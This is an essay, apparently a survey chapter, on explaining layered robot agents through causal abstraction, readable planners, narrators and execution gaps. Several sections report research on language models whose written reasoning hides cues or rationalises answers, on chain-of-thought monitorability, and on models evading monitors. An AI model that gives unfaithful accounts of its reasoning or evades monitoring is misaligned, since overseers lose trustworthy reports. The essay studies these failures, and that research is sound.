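In 1975, Hilary Putnam gave the example of a board with two holes, a round one an inch across and a square one an inch wide. A rigid square peg slightly less than an inch wide passes through the square hole but not the round one. In principle, someone could deduce this by calculating the movements of every particle in the board and the peg. Putnam thought that the shapes and the rigidity explain it better. That explanation holds for both a wooden peg and a steel one, while the calculation applies to a single peg and buries the relevant facts among irrelevant ones.

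Under Stephen Yablo's principle of proportionality, an explanation should include what made a difference to the effect and leave out details that did not. Geiger and colleagues recount his example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red and pecks at a crimson target. Saying that it pecked because the target was crimson wrongly suggests that it would not have pecked at a scarlet one, so "because it was red" is the better explanation. Likewise, if the hand would have gone to the same place in the evening, the exact activations that the words "pick up the soup" produced in this morning's light are too specific a cause.

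A subgoal doesn't turn a motor, but it can explain why the hand reached the soup if it ensures that some suitable movement will occur. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit called this kind of explanation "program explanation" in 1990, in response to the kind of objection that says only the details do any physical work. When a flask of boiling water cracks, a particular molecule breaks the first bond in the glass. The water's temperature doesn't break the bond, but it ensures that some molecule will have enough energy to do so. If that molecule had missed, another would have cracked the flask.

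These arguments support a high-level explanation only when the high-level property makes the difference to what the agent does. "It went left because the soup was there" is simple and concerns the right sort of thing, but with the memorising controller, the hand would have gone left even if the soup had been elsewhere.

The arguments also involve comparing explanations of the same fact, and it is easy to change the fact without noticing. A question such as "why the soup?" usually has an unspoken contrast, here "rather than the butter". A good answer identifies something that, had it been different, would have led to the butter. The plan may well qualify, because a planner that had chosen "pick up the butter" would have sent the hand elsewhere. If the question is instead why the hand approached from the left rather than from above, a subgoal that allows both approaches can't explain it.

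Merging values can remove the information needed to answer such a question. A simple model in which every successful grasp counts as "reaches the soup" can satisfy the equation perfectly but cannot explain differences between grasps. To explain why a grasp came from the left, someone would have to split that value and add variables that account for the differences, such as the position of a milk carton beside the can.

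### The triviality objection

The equation requires a mapping between the two models, and its significance depends heavily on which mappings are allowed. Putnam and John Searle first raised this problem about computers. If a physical object runs a program whenever its successive states can be paired with the program's, then almost everything runs almost every program, because nothing restricts the pairing. Searle remarked that the wall behind him would be running the WordStar word processor. The standard reply was that the object must also have parts that correspond to the program's parts, and that changing one part must affect the others as the program implies. Causal abstraction is a precise version of that requirement.

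Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that even this is not enough. Networks tend to spread a concept over many neurons, so researchers usually re-express activations in new coordinates before aligning them with the simple model's variables. The paper proves that if any reversible re-expression is allowed, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs it. The proof assumes that the inputs can be listed, that no layer loses information about the input, that every layer can still lead to every output, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm to fit.

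The rough reason is that if a layer's activations still contain the whole input, a flexible enough mapping can extract it, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and set the activations to produce that output. The mapping then implements the algorithm, and the network does little more than store the input.

This also works on the memorising controller if its activations differ between the two layouts, even though its movements do not. Suppose the simple model has an internal variable for the side the named object is on. Copying this value between scenes gives 8 matches out of 16 with a straightforward mapping, and an unrestricted mapping can give 14. The two remaining failures are the pairs in which base and source are the same scene in the exchanged layout. Copying a value onto itself changes nothing, so the hand still goes to the wrong side. A tester who left out those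 two pairs would find that all the others matched, even though the description is false.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues found the same effect in real networks. One of their tasks was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". They used a flexible mapping to align an algorithm for this task with language models whose weights were still random, and the interchange score was 100% even though the models could not do the task at all.

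#### Restricting the mapping

The most common reply is to allow only simple mappings, such as rotations of the activations or other linear functions. The reason is a well-supported hypothesis that networks mostly store concepts as directions in activation space. In the experiment with random language models, linear mappings came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained. But the hypothesis may not hold everywhere. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, mention small networks that store sequences of symbols in a clearly non-linear way, but know of no large pretrained language model that stores a causal variable like that. Robot controllers are a separate question, and if they do store variables non-linearly, a tester who assumes linearity could miss a true description.

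False descriptions can also pass when the mapping is linear. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) considered the hypothesis that a language model makes a verb plural when the subject of the sentence is a woman. No competent model does this. But a model's activations may have one direction that differs between "man" and "woman", and another that pushes the next verb towards the singular or the plural. A linear mapping can combine the two into a single value. Copying that value from a sentence about a woman into one about a man then makes the verb plural, so the hypothesis passes even though the model never connects the two directions.

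Their second case is more believable than that hypothesis. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. Sutter, Yao and colleagues looked for a "carry" variable in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model. Using a mapping only slightly more flexible than a rotation, they found one, and copying "no carry" from another sum into this one could turn the answer from 91 into 81. But when they deleted the two dimensions involved, the model's accuracy at addition only fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model hardly needed them, though not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part. They conclude that matching under intervention is necessary for a faithful description but not sufficient. The memorising controller could mislead a tester in the same way if a linear mapping tied a direction that registers the layout to one that steers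 the hand.

Geiger, Harding and Icard respond differently. They are willing to accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements any algorithm that some mapping can find in it, because the mapping gives control over the network. But they deny that every such algorithm explains anything. People want explanations that tell them what a system will do in cases they have not yet seen, and contrived mappings are poor at this. For example, when Sutter, Minder and colleagues fitted a mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, the score was low.

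This reply seems more useful because it leads to a test that does not depend on knowing in advance how networks store information. However, the new cases need to change where the objects are. If every recording also had the jam on the left, a tester could check "the hand goes to the named object" on jam, find that it holds, and learn nothing.

Layered agents have an advantage over a single network here because their subgoal is a separate piece of text. A tester can replace it without needing a learned mapping to find where the agent stores the named object, and a camera can record which object the hand reaches. The 16 label swaps in the example therefore used no mapping that someone could have adjusted to make the explanation fit. The objection is much more serious for claims about what happens inside the controller.

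### How much error an explanation can bear

Taken strictly, the equation nearly always fails somewhere for trained networks. Geiger and colleagues therefore define an approximate version, in which a description passes if its average score over a chosen set of interventions is above a cutoff. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) treats any abstraction learned from data as inherently approximate.

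The same controller can pass or fail depending on which interventions are tested and how errors are measured. Suppose a tester of the memorising controller draws scenes from a kitchen where the counter has its training layout 99% of the time. The description "the hand goes to the named object" then matches 99% of label swaps and would pass a 95% cutoff. If both layouts are equally common, the score is 50%. Geiger and colleagues also mention a stricter measure that uses the largest error instead of the average, and the description fails completely on that measure.

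An average can also misrepresent the size of the errors. In one example, a simple model of addition works only in multiples of ten. If it rounds both numbers down before adding, its result matches the true sum, rounded down to the nearest ten, for 55 of the 100 possible pairs of final digits. For the other 45, where the final digits carry, the result is ten too low. The average error across all 100 pairs is 4.5, but every individual error is either zero or ten.

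Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, recommend looking for the inputs on which a description holds instead of settling for one score. They connect two inputs if swaps between them match the description's predictions in both directions, search for groups in which nearly all pairs are connected, and train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. They tried this on a small language model that had learned to evaluate the logical formula "(A and B) or C" with 99.7% accuracy. A set of activations that seemed to represent the answer scored only about 0.78. The inputs fell into two groups. Whenever "A and B" was false, the answer depended on C alone, so activations that tracked only C looked as if they represented the whole answer. The low score came from a missing variable, not from noise, and adding "A and B" to the description improved it.

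In the soup and butter example, the same procedure would group the two scenes that use the training layout and leave out the others. The resulting description is that the hand goes to the named object as long as the counter is arranged as it was in training. This restricted description has no errors within its limits, and users can learn from it that changing the counter's arrangement matters.

Eliminating all error is not a sensible goal in itself. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that any circuit (a working part of a network) is a perfect but useless interpretation of itself. Geiger, Harding and Icard add that a simpler description with some errors may explain more than an exact one. Suppose a controller locates the named object but confuses the soup with the tomato sauce in dim light. An exact description would include the confusion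 as a rule that on the command "soup", the hand goes to the soup, or in dim light perhaps to the sauce. The simpler description, "the hand goes to the named object", is wrong in those cases, but it lets an engineer call them mistakes and look for their source in the controller's vision.

The memorising controller has no process for locating objects, so its failures in the exchanged layout are not mistakes of that kind. Both controllers might score 95% in the same kitchen, but better lighting would help only the one that confuses the cans.

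## How readable the strategic layer itself is

Replacing "soup" with "butter" is easy because the subgoal is plain text, but that text doesn't show how the strategic layer chose "soup". In most current robots, that layer is a language model, which is a neural network like the controller, so its readable output doesn't make it transparent. A few researchers have instead built planners that choose subgoals by a short calculation or a set of rules, but even these have parts that nobody can read.

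### Planners built to be readable

Stein (2021), in *Generating High-Quality Explanations for Navigation in Partially-Revealed Environments*, describes a simulated robot that has to reach a given position in a building it has only partly mapped. Its subgoals are frontiers, the boundaries between space it has observed and space it has not. Beyond a frontier there is either a route to the goal or a dead end. The planner computes the expected cost of each subgoal $a$ and picks the cheapest:

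$$Q(a) = D(a) + P_S(a)\,R_S(a) + \big(1-P_S(a)\big)\Big[R_E(a) + \min_{a' \neq a} Q(a')\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the distance to the frontier, $P_S$ is the probability that the goal can be reached that way, $R_S$ is the remaining cost if it can, and $R_E$ is the cost of exploring a dead end. The last term is the cost of the best remaining subgoal, starting from where the robot would then be. An ordinary route planner, not a learned controller, drives the robot to the frontier.

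Suppose two corridors each start 10 metres away. If a corridor leads to the goal, the goal is 20 metres further on. If it doesn't, the robot wastes 10 metres and needs another 40 to reach the goal another way. (The real planner calculates the 40 metres from its estimates for the other frontiers.) The robot gives the left corridor a 0.8 probability of leading to the goal and the right one 0.3. The expected distances are 10 + 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 50 = 36 metres for the left and 10 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 50 = 51 metres for the right, so it goes left.

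If a person asks why the system didn't take the right-hand corridor, it searches for estimates that would have reversed the choice. It adjusts the network that produces the estimates, a little at a time, until the estimated distance is shorter for the right-hand corridor, and then describes the changes in template sentences. In this example, it might report that it would have gone right if it had estimated 0.5 for the left corridor and 0.6 for the right, which gives distances of 45 and 42 metres. To keep the explanation short, it mentions only the few estimates that matter most.

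Such an explanation is faithful because the robot uses the formula to make the choice. It can also help correct the robot. Stein tested this on the 50 trials in simulated university buildings where the planner had done worst compared with a simple planner that treats unseen space as empty. In each trial, he applied the changes from one explanation at the start of the longest run of bad choices. With explanations limited to four estimates, the average distance travelled fell from 124 to 94, still more than the simple planner's 85.

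The explanation doesn't cover how the estimates are produced. A neural network computes the 0.8 from a panoramic image and the positions of the goal and the frontier, and the formula doesn't show why the left corridor looked promising. In one of Stein's simulated mazes, a green path on the ground marks the only route. When the robot took a wrong turn, its explanation was that it would have chosen the correct route if it had given that route a higher probability. That is true, but it doesn't show how the green path affected the network's estimate.

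The estimates may also not mean what their labels suggest. Stein acknowledges that the network may need to output artificially high probabilities to perform well, so that the robot doesn't pass over a possible route. An estimate of 0.8 would still determine the choice exactly as the formula implies, but a person who read it as an 80% chance would be misled.

*SkillTree* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a decision tree as the strategic layer of a simulated robot arm. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a choice. Each question compares one measurement with a threshold, such as whether an object's coordinate is at most −1.29. Every ten time steps, the tree picks one of 16 skills (8 in one of the test environments), and a learned network turns the skill and the current state into movements.

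The tree performs about as well as a neural network. In a kitchen task with four subtasks, including opening a microwave and moving a kettle, a tree with 64 endpoints completed 3.25 subtasks on average, while a system that used a neural network to pick the skills completed 3.08. A tree only three questions deep completed 3.03. Wen and colleagues trained these small trees to imitate a more complicated one, but the small tree then runs the robot itself, so it is not a surrogate.

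An explanation from this planner is a path through the tree that might end in "so use skill 7". A reader can check every comparison on the path and still not know what the arm is about to do, because skill 7 is an entry in a learned table. To find out what each skill does, Wen and colleagues had the agent use one skill throughout and recorded which subtasks it completed. Skills differed in which subtasks they tended to complete, and the same skill could complete more than one. Calling a skill "the kettle skill" would therefore be a claim about the controller that needs testing.

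Stein's system has an opaque network before its readable calculation, while SkillTree has one afterward. With camera input, SkillTree would probably also need an opaque network before the calculation to extract positions from the images, because its tree takes positions as numbers and, as the paper acknowledges, is poorly suited to images.

### When the planner is a language model

A language model can handle requests that fixed formulas and trees were not designed for, but the same network produces both the subgoal and the stated reason for it. A planner that writes "the milk is blocking the soup, so move the milk first" may have picked the milk for that reason, or because the milk came first in the description of the scene.

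The text often omits the comparison a user would ask about. *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026) examined a language-model planner for household agents that gives reasons for each available action. Each reason tended to rest on a single assumption, for example, that the bathroom cabinet might contain something useful. The text did not relate these assumptions to one another, so it could not show why the agent checked that cabinet first.

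Plans in plain English can also be padded. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) compared a language model's plans for tasks on websites with human plans based on expert annotations. The model's English plans averaged 5.5 steps, while the human plans averaged 3.0, and 29.4% of the model's steps matched nothing in the human plan. That share fell to 15.4% when the model had to write in a formal planning language.

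#### Hidden cues and altered reasoning

Most tests of whether stated reasons are true use question-answering language models, not robot planners. Turpin and colleagues established the method in 2023, as Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026). They added cues to prompts, such as a pattern in the positions of the right answers or a suggestion from an authority. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models' written reasoning did not mention them.

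In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed the model's reasoning instead of the question. They cut the reasoning short after each sentence and asked for an answer. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on school science questions. They also inserted mistakes into the reasoning. In one problem, the model had to take 24% of 30%, which is 7.2%. When they changed the 24 to 20, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct answer.

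The model relied most on its written reasoning for the algebra problems, where reasoning raised its score from 28% to 43%. But it also relied heavily on its written reasoning for a set of logic questions where reasoning raised its score by only one percentage point. So a model may follow its written reasoning even when that reasoning hardly helps. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models' reasoning was less faithful on most of the tasks they studied.

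In more recent tests, models varied widely in how often they acknowledged a cue that had influenced their answer. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. Young then tested 12 openly available reasoning models on 498 questions with six kinds of cue and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Part of this spread may come from the scoring, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Zaman and Srivastava argued that a text that omits a cue may be incomplete without being unfaithful.

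Which text people read also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that models often acknowledged a cue in their reasoning but not in the answer they gave the user. Someone who read only the answers would have missed 55.4% of the acknowledgments. In 11.8% of the cases where a cue influenced the model, neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned it. A robot's log that keeps a one-line reason for each subgoal but discards the reasoning before it may also omit cues that the reasoning acknowledged.

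#### Unfaithful reasons without planted cues

Planted cues are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning in ordinary questions. They gave models 4,834 pairs of questions that compared the same two things in opposite orders, where exactly one answer in each pair should be yes. For example, when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. In one typical response, it reasoned correctly from the hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. This time it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

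A pair counted as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the error fitted a general leaning towards yes or no on similar questions. By this measure, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning on two pairs out of 4,834. The cause is less certain. Word order may affect which facts a model recalls, and those facts may then really determine the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues think rationalisation is more likely, partly because they could detect some of the leaning in a model's activations before it had written any reasoning.

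A robot planner could have the same fault. It might say yes and give a good reason when asked whether to move the milk before the soup, then also say yes when asked whether to move the soup before the milk. Someone who asked only one of these questions would have no reason to suspect a problem.

Direct evidence from inside a model is rarer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes how Anthropic traced the computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found cases where the model wrote plausible reasoning to support a given answer, although a different computation had produced it and the text gave no sign of this.

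#### From stated reasons to a stated decision

Poker is closer to choosing a subgoal, because the player has to weigh estimates and commit to one of a few options. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models write down their chance of winning, the chance they would need to justify a bet, the rule they were applying and their decision, and then act. In the main experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 acted against its stated decision only 0.7% of the time. (An automatic reader that guessed the decision from free text put the figure at 26.4%, mostly because it picked up options that the model had mentioned and rejected.)

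The decision did not always follow from the reasons, however. In one hand, Haiku estimated its chance of winning at 0.42 and the required chance at 0.167. Under the rule it had just written down, it should have raised, but it decided to call, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Such misapplied rules made up 33.4% of the errors that Wang could interpret, and in 99.5% of them the model chose the more cautious option. Instructing the model to apply the rule mechanically cut misapplications from 13.9% to 6.8% of all decisions. Something besides the stated rule must therefore have influenced the choice, and a tendency toward caution seems to have contributed. DeepSeek-Reasoner misapplied its rule much less often, in 8% of its interpretable errors.

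This kind of failure would be easy to miss in a robot, because its movement would match the subgoal. The error would come earlier, between the planner's reasons and the subgoal.

### Whether choosing a subgoal requires written reasoning

Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well, as *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which Emmons co-wrote, offers a possible explanation. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass information upward through a fixed number of layers to produce each word. Results from a late layer can return to an early one only through the words the model has written. A calculation that needs more steps in sequence than the layers can perform must therefore pass through the text.

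The argument has limits, most of which Korbak and colleagues state. It shows that some of the reasoning must be in the text, but other relevant reasoning may be missing. The words may not have their usual meaning, although they probably do because the model was trained on human language. When a task doesn't need written reasoning, a model may still write it out of habit, but not reliably. The argument fails for models that can reason at length in vectors, such as the robot model of Wu, Matsushima and Ota.

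Two experiments from 2026 support the core of this claim. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that Gemma 2 9B, a small language model, had answered correctly. They altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. The harder a set of questions was for the model, the more often the altered step led to a wrong answer.

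| Questions | Model's usual accuracy | Wrong answer after an altered step |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning tasks | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The type of alteration varied across sets, but the trend held when Jia and Mu kept the type fixed. The trend was weaker in a model trained specifically to reason, which recovered from most alterations. A correct answer is also ambiguous in this test, because the model may have corrected the altered step or not used it at all.

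The other experiment, in *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), tested single models that reason and then act. Their task involved moving computer files that might be locked. When the models used their own reasoning, they never moved a locked file. The experimenters then gave them reasoning written for a case that was the same except that the file was unlocked. With that reasoning, one model moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases, and another did so in 41 of 104.

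In a harder version, the file's status changed once before the decision. The first model could apparently keep track of this change only in writing. When it acted without reasoning, it mostly relied on the outdated status. If it had written reasoning to use, its actions depended largely on that text, and changing the file's actual history while keeping the text fixed made a difference in at most two cases.

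Whether a planner needs written reasoning depends on the subgoal. Getting from "put the soup in the basket" to "pick up the soup" takes hardly any reasoning, and the planner of Shi and colleagues is trained to output such commands directly. If it also wrote a reason, nothing would ensure that the reason was true. Packing for London takes more reasoning, because the planner has to find the destination and dates, look up the weather and work out which clothes suit it. Keeping count also takes written reasoning, at least for a model with no other memory. The robots of Lu and colleagues rarely pressed a button the right number of times unless they had both a log and written reasoning.

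Engineers could test whether the planner relies on its written reasoning by switching that reasoning off. If the planner picks the same subgoals without it, the necessity argument gives no reason to trust the text. If its choices get much worse, the planner probably relies on the text to some extent, though *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) cautions that a model which relies on its text may still do part of its computation without writing it down.

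Text that a planner needs to write to do its task may still not answer the user's question. The planner may need to write that the soup and the milk both belong in the basket and that neither is there yet. But the order may not matter to the task, so the planner can choose what to fetch first without any reasoning and add a reason afterwards. If a user asks "why the soup first?", the answer is about that choice, which the argument from necessity doesn't cover.

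Models will also likely need written reasoning for fewer tasks as they become able to do more within their layers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that the risk of the model evading monitors may be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning. Many everyday subgoals are probably tasks like these.

### Narrators

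A narrator produces its explanation afterwards, from a recording or a log. The narrator in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* (Admoni, 2026) converts an agent's recorded experience into text. A language model then writes several summaries of the agent's strategy and typical failures across many runs, and the system merges them into one. These summaries closely matched experts' analyses, and users strongly preferred them to selected recordings of the agent. But Admoni notes that the more abstract and fluent a summary is, the harder it is to assess its faithfulness.

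Merging summaries removes errors that occur in only one of them, but not errors that come from the recordings themselves. Suppose a robot has fetched the soup 100 times and has always moved the milk first. The narrator writes that the robot moves the milk because it blocks the soup. In fact, the planner goes through the objects in the order the scene description lists them, and the milk is always listed first. If the milk was in front of the soup in all 100 runs, both explanations fit every recording, and even the most skilled narrator couldn't tell from the recordings which one is correct.

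The narrator is right about the pattern, and its summary will predict the robot's behaviour well as long as the milk stays where it is. But if someone puts the milk at the far end of the counter, the stated reason implies that the robot will leave it alone, and the robot will move it anyway. A few such runs among the 100 would expose the mistake, provided the summary didn't drop them as exceptions. Access to the planner's own text might not help, since the planner may have written the same wrong reason.

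Researchers can test a suspected cause by changing it and running the system again. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) did this on a large scale for language models. In one example, Gemma 3 27B was explaining code that contained a random-number function, and it gave the function's range as 2 to 9 when the correct range was 2 to 11. The function's inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 of 30 attempts to 1 of 30. Without this test, a narrator might reasonably have blamed careless arithmetic.

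Karvonen and colleagues still expect many of the explanations to be partly wrong or to miss important causes, even though another AI model ran several such experiments for each explanation it wrote. They treat only the measured effects of the changes as established. They also tested whether information from inside a model would help an observer predict those effects, but three tools that describe a model's activations brought no improvement over reading the transcript alone. The tools' descriptions usually covered both the suspected cause and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected the two.

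A language-model planner asked to justify an earlier subgoal is in much the same position as a narrator, because it is explaining a choice that has already been made. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the results of their experiments, and the models became better at predicting whether a given change to the prompt would alter their own behaviour. Training them to explain that behaviour in their own words had mixed results.

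## Whether the controller does what the subgoal says

An execution gap exists when the controller receives a subgoal that is right for the situation but brings about something else. For example, a planner may give its true reason for choosing the soup, but the gripper may close on the butter. The size of the gap is the share of attempts with a correct, received subgoal in which the outcome does not match that subgoal. Attempts also fail when the planner names the wrong can or when the subgoal is out of date because the can has just slipped, but the controller does not cause those failures.

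When a controller fails to carry out a subgoal, the subgoal may still explain what the robot was doing. Someone who read "pick up the soup" would still understand the robot's behavior if the arm reached for the soup and dropped it, but not if it reached for the butter. *APT* (2026), which describes a way to pretrain the part of a vision-language-action model that produces movements, separates physical-execution failures from language-following failures, which include carrying out the wrong subtask, changing subtask at the wrong time and going for the wrong object. In 20 trials per controller on chains of tasks, the new controller did better mainly because it made fewer language-following errors.

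### Correct plans and wrong movements

Wu and colleagues measured the gap in a single model that writes a plan and then acts. They trained it on robot recordings that Gemini 2.5 Pro had divided into steps, each with a short text plan. With the smallest of three training sets, the plans for familiar tasks were always correct, yet the robot failed in 8% of trials. The training method helps to explain this, because it teaches the model to reproduce the text plans and the recorded movements but doesn't check whether a movement achieves what the text describes.

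Their remedy works while the robot is running. After writing a step of the plan, the model generates ten candidate movement sequences, each lasting until the model would next stop to write. Ten copies of the simulation run these sequences. GPT-4o then receives the step and images from before and after each sequence, and judges whether the robot has achieved the step. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

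| Test | Training set | Success without selection | Success with selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | Small | 92% | 96% |
| Familiar tasks | Medium | 86% | 94% |
| Familiar tasks | Large | 89% | 97% |
| Reworded instructions | Large | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described differently | Large | 81% | 91% |
| Other objects added or replaced | Large | 91% | 98% |
| New background and camera angle | Large | 25% | 45% |
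| New combinations of familiar steps | Small | 18% | 16% |
| New combinations of familiar steps | Medium | 23% | 26% |
| New combinations of familiar steps | Large | 38% | 53% |

Selection can help only if at least one of the candidates is good. Among the new combinations, success at putting the cream cheese and the tomato sauce in the basket rose from 30% to 82%, but success with the milk and the butter rose only from 0% to 4%. If the failures had been random, ten attempts should have helped much more, so the candidates for the milk and the butter probably shared a fault.

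The method also needs a simulator and a judge. In these experiments, the robot itself acted in a simulation, so the copies could predict outcomes almost exactly and trying a bad candidate did no harm. A physical robot would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed digital copy of them, and the gains would probably be smaller. GPT-4o sometimes misjudged whether the gripper was touching an object, and it made more mistakes when objects hid one another. Each query took 7 to 10 seconds, although the system ran queries in the background.

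Selection makes the plan a better forecast, but it doesn't show why the controller produced a particular movement. Suppose a controller ignores the text and reaches at random for the soup, the butter or the cream cheese. The chance that all ten candidates miss the soup is (2/3)¹⁰, or about 2%, so with a perfect judge the plan "pick up the soup" would come true 98% of the time. Replacing "soup" with "butter" would send the arm to the butter, but only because the judge uses the text to choose a candidate. The high success rate is therefore not evidence of how the controller works.

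### Commands that the controller cannot follow

Controllers can systematically go for the wrong object. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Luo (2026) tested vision-language-action models and related controllers in simulation and on real robots. When the instructions named a visible object that was not the usual target in that scene, all the controllers mostly picked up the usual target instead. Changing the instruction did affect their performance, so the words had some influence, but not enough to redirect the arm. A high success rate on the usual tasks can hide this fault.

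*Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (Chen, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that repeatedly issued the right command without getting the right action. The planner, Gemini 3.0, directed a real robot arm through a controller whose training data did not contain the word "screw". Each time the planner issued "grasp the screw", the controller grasped some other object, although someone reading the log would find sensible commands throughout. The planner could order the robot to drop that object, but then it could only repeat the same command.

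They address this by training the controller on a wider range of commands. These include simple motions ("move left"), paths for the gripper across the camera image, points in the image ("grasp the object at [x, y]") and combinations of these, as well as tasks and subtasks such as "reach for the carrot". They used AI models to generate nearly two million such commands for existing recordings, which originally had about 38,000 task labels.

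In the screw task, the robot completed an average of 30% of the steps when the planner could use only subtasks, and 80% when the planner could choose among several kinds of command. Over all ten tasks in that experiment, the averages were 64% and 84%. In a separate experiment, a person chose the commands, issuing at most one every two seconds, and the robot succeeded nearly every time. Commands that pointed to a place in the image worked best for objects whose names were new to the controller. The size of the execution gap therefore depends on the wording of the command as well as on the controller. For example, the controller may carry out only one of "grasp the screw" and "grasp the object at [x, y]", even when both refer to the same screw.

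Commands that work better may explain less of what the agent is doing. Chen and colleagues expect that "move up and left" would have worked where "grasp the screw" failed, but an onlooker would also need the planner's reasoning to know that the screw was the target. The controller also does more than a motion command specifies. On the command "move left", it typically moved left and down towards an object if the gripper was empty, and left and up towards a container if the gripper was full. Chen and colleagues suggest that it had learned which tasks usually involve moving left in a given scene. A log of motion commands can therefore give the correct direction but omit the arm's destination.

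More detailed instructions also help only if the controller can follow them. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) distinguishes instructions about what to do from instructions about how to do it, such as where to grasp an object or which path to take. Current models did not clearly follow the second kind, even when they were designed to follow instructions better. If a planner told such a controller to "pick up the soup by the rim", the readable account would be more detailed but not more accurate.

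### How the controller and the stopping rule affect success

Hu and colleagues tested different controllers under the same planner, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their short tasks involved moving one object, and their long tasks two or three. The last column of the table shows how often the long tasks would succeed if each move succeeded independently at the short-task rate.

| Controller | Short tasks | Long tasks | Long tasks, calculated |
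|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 75.8% | 52.4% | 55% |
| 1 billion parameters | 63.4% | 41.3% | 37% |
| 1 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 54.6% | 7.5% | 27% |

The larger controller did better, which Hu and colleagues attribute mainly to its better instruction-following. The fine-tuned controller's result is more surprising, because its extra training used demonstrations from the same simulator as the test. It did worse even on the short tasks, and on the long tasks it did far worse than an accumulation of single failures would explain. This calculation is rough, since the objects differ and a planner can retry a failed step, but it suggests that the controller had a particular problem with sequences of commands.

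Hu and colleagues attribute this to fine-tuning, which they say often makes a controller worse at following instructions, even slightly reworded ones. To test this, they took another planner and controller and fine-tuned the controller on a single instruction. Success on two-step tasks fell from 73.3% to 32.0%.

Poor instruction-following is so damaging because a planner can act only through its commands. It handles a new task by combining familiar skills, and it corrects a mistake by issuing a different command. If the controller makes the same movement for every command, the planner can do neither. A bigger planner doesn't solve this problem. With reasoning switched on, the smallest planner Hu and colleagues tested succeeded in 58.2% of long tasks and the largest in 53.1%. So better planning text doesn't guarantee that the robot will do what the text describes.

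The stopping rule also affects success. With a fixed interval of eight seconds, the robot succeeded in 52.4% of long tasks. A success detector raised this to 57.4%, but it had access to simulator data on which objects were touching. When the planner had to estimate how long each command would take, the success rate was only 43.5%, probably because the controller's speed is hard to predict.

Hu and colleagues also deliberately corrupted the detector's output. An error rate of 10% did no harm, but at higher rates, false reports of success sharply reduced performance because the planner moved on too early. These errors also make the readable account false, since the log shows a step as finished when it is not. Missed successes did less damage. However, the researchers generated errors independently at each check, while a real detector might keep missing the same success for a long time.

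### Who fixes the meaning of a subgoal

The effect of a subgoal such as "pick up the soup" depends on how the controller has learned to respond to it, and training can move that response away from the phrase's ordinary meaning.

One way to prevent this is to train the controller on human instructions and then freeze it, so that later training cannot change it. In *Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals*, Ahuja, Kopparapu and colleagues (2023) recorded pairs of people playing a 3D game, one typing instructions and the other carrying them out, and trained the controller to imitate the second person. They then froze the controller and trained a planner, partly to imitate the typed instructions and partly to earn rewards for reaching a golden apple behind a gate. They point out that the two layers cannot develop a private code because the controller still responds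 to commands as it learned to from people.

Even when the controller is frozen, the planner can learn to misuse words. The memorising controller described earlier goes left for "soup" wherever the soup is. If the butter is on the left and the planner is rewarded for fetching butter, it can learn to issue "pick up the soup" because that sends the controller left. Making the planner imitate human instructions, as Ahuja and colleagues did, discourages this. Imitation was also necessary for learning in their experiments, where a planner trained on rewards alone learned none of the tasks.

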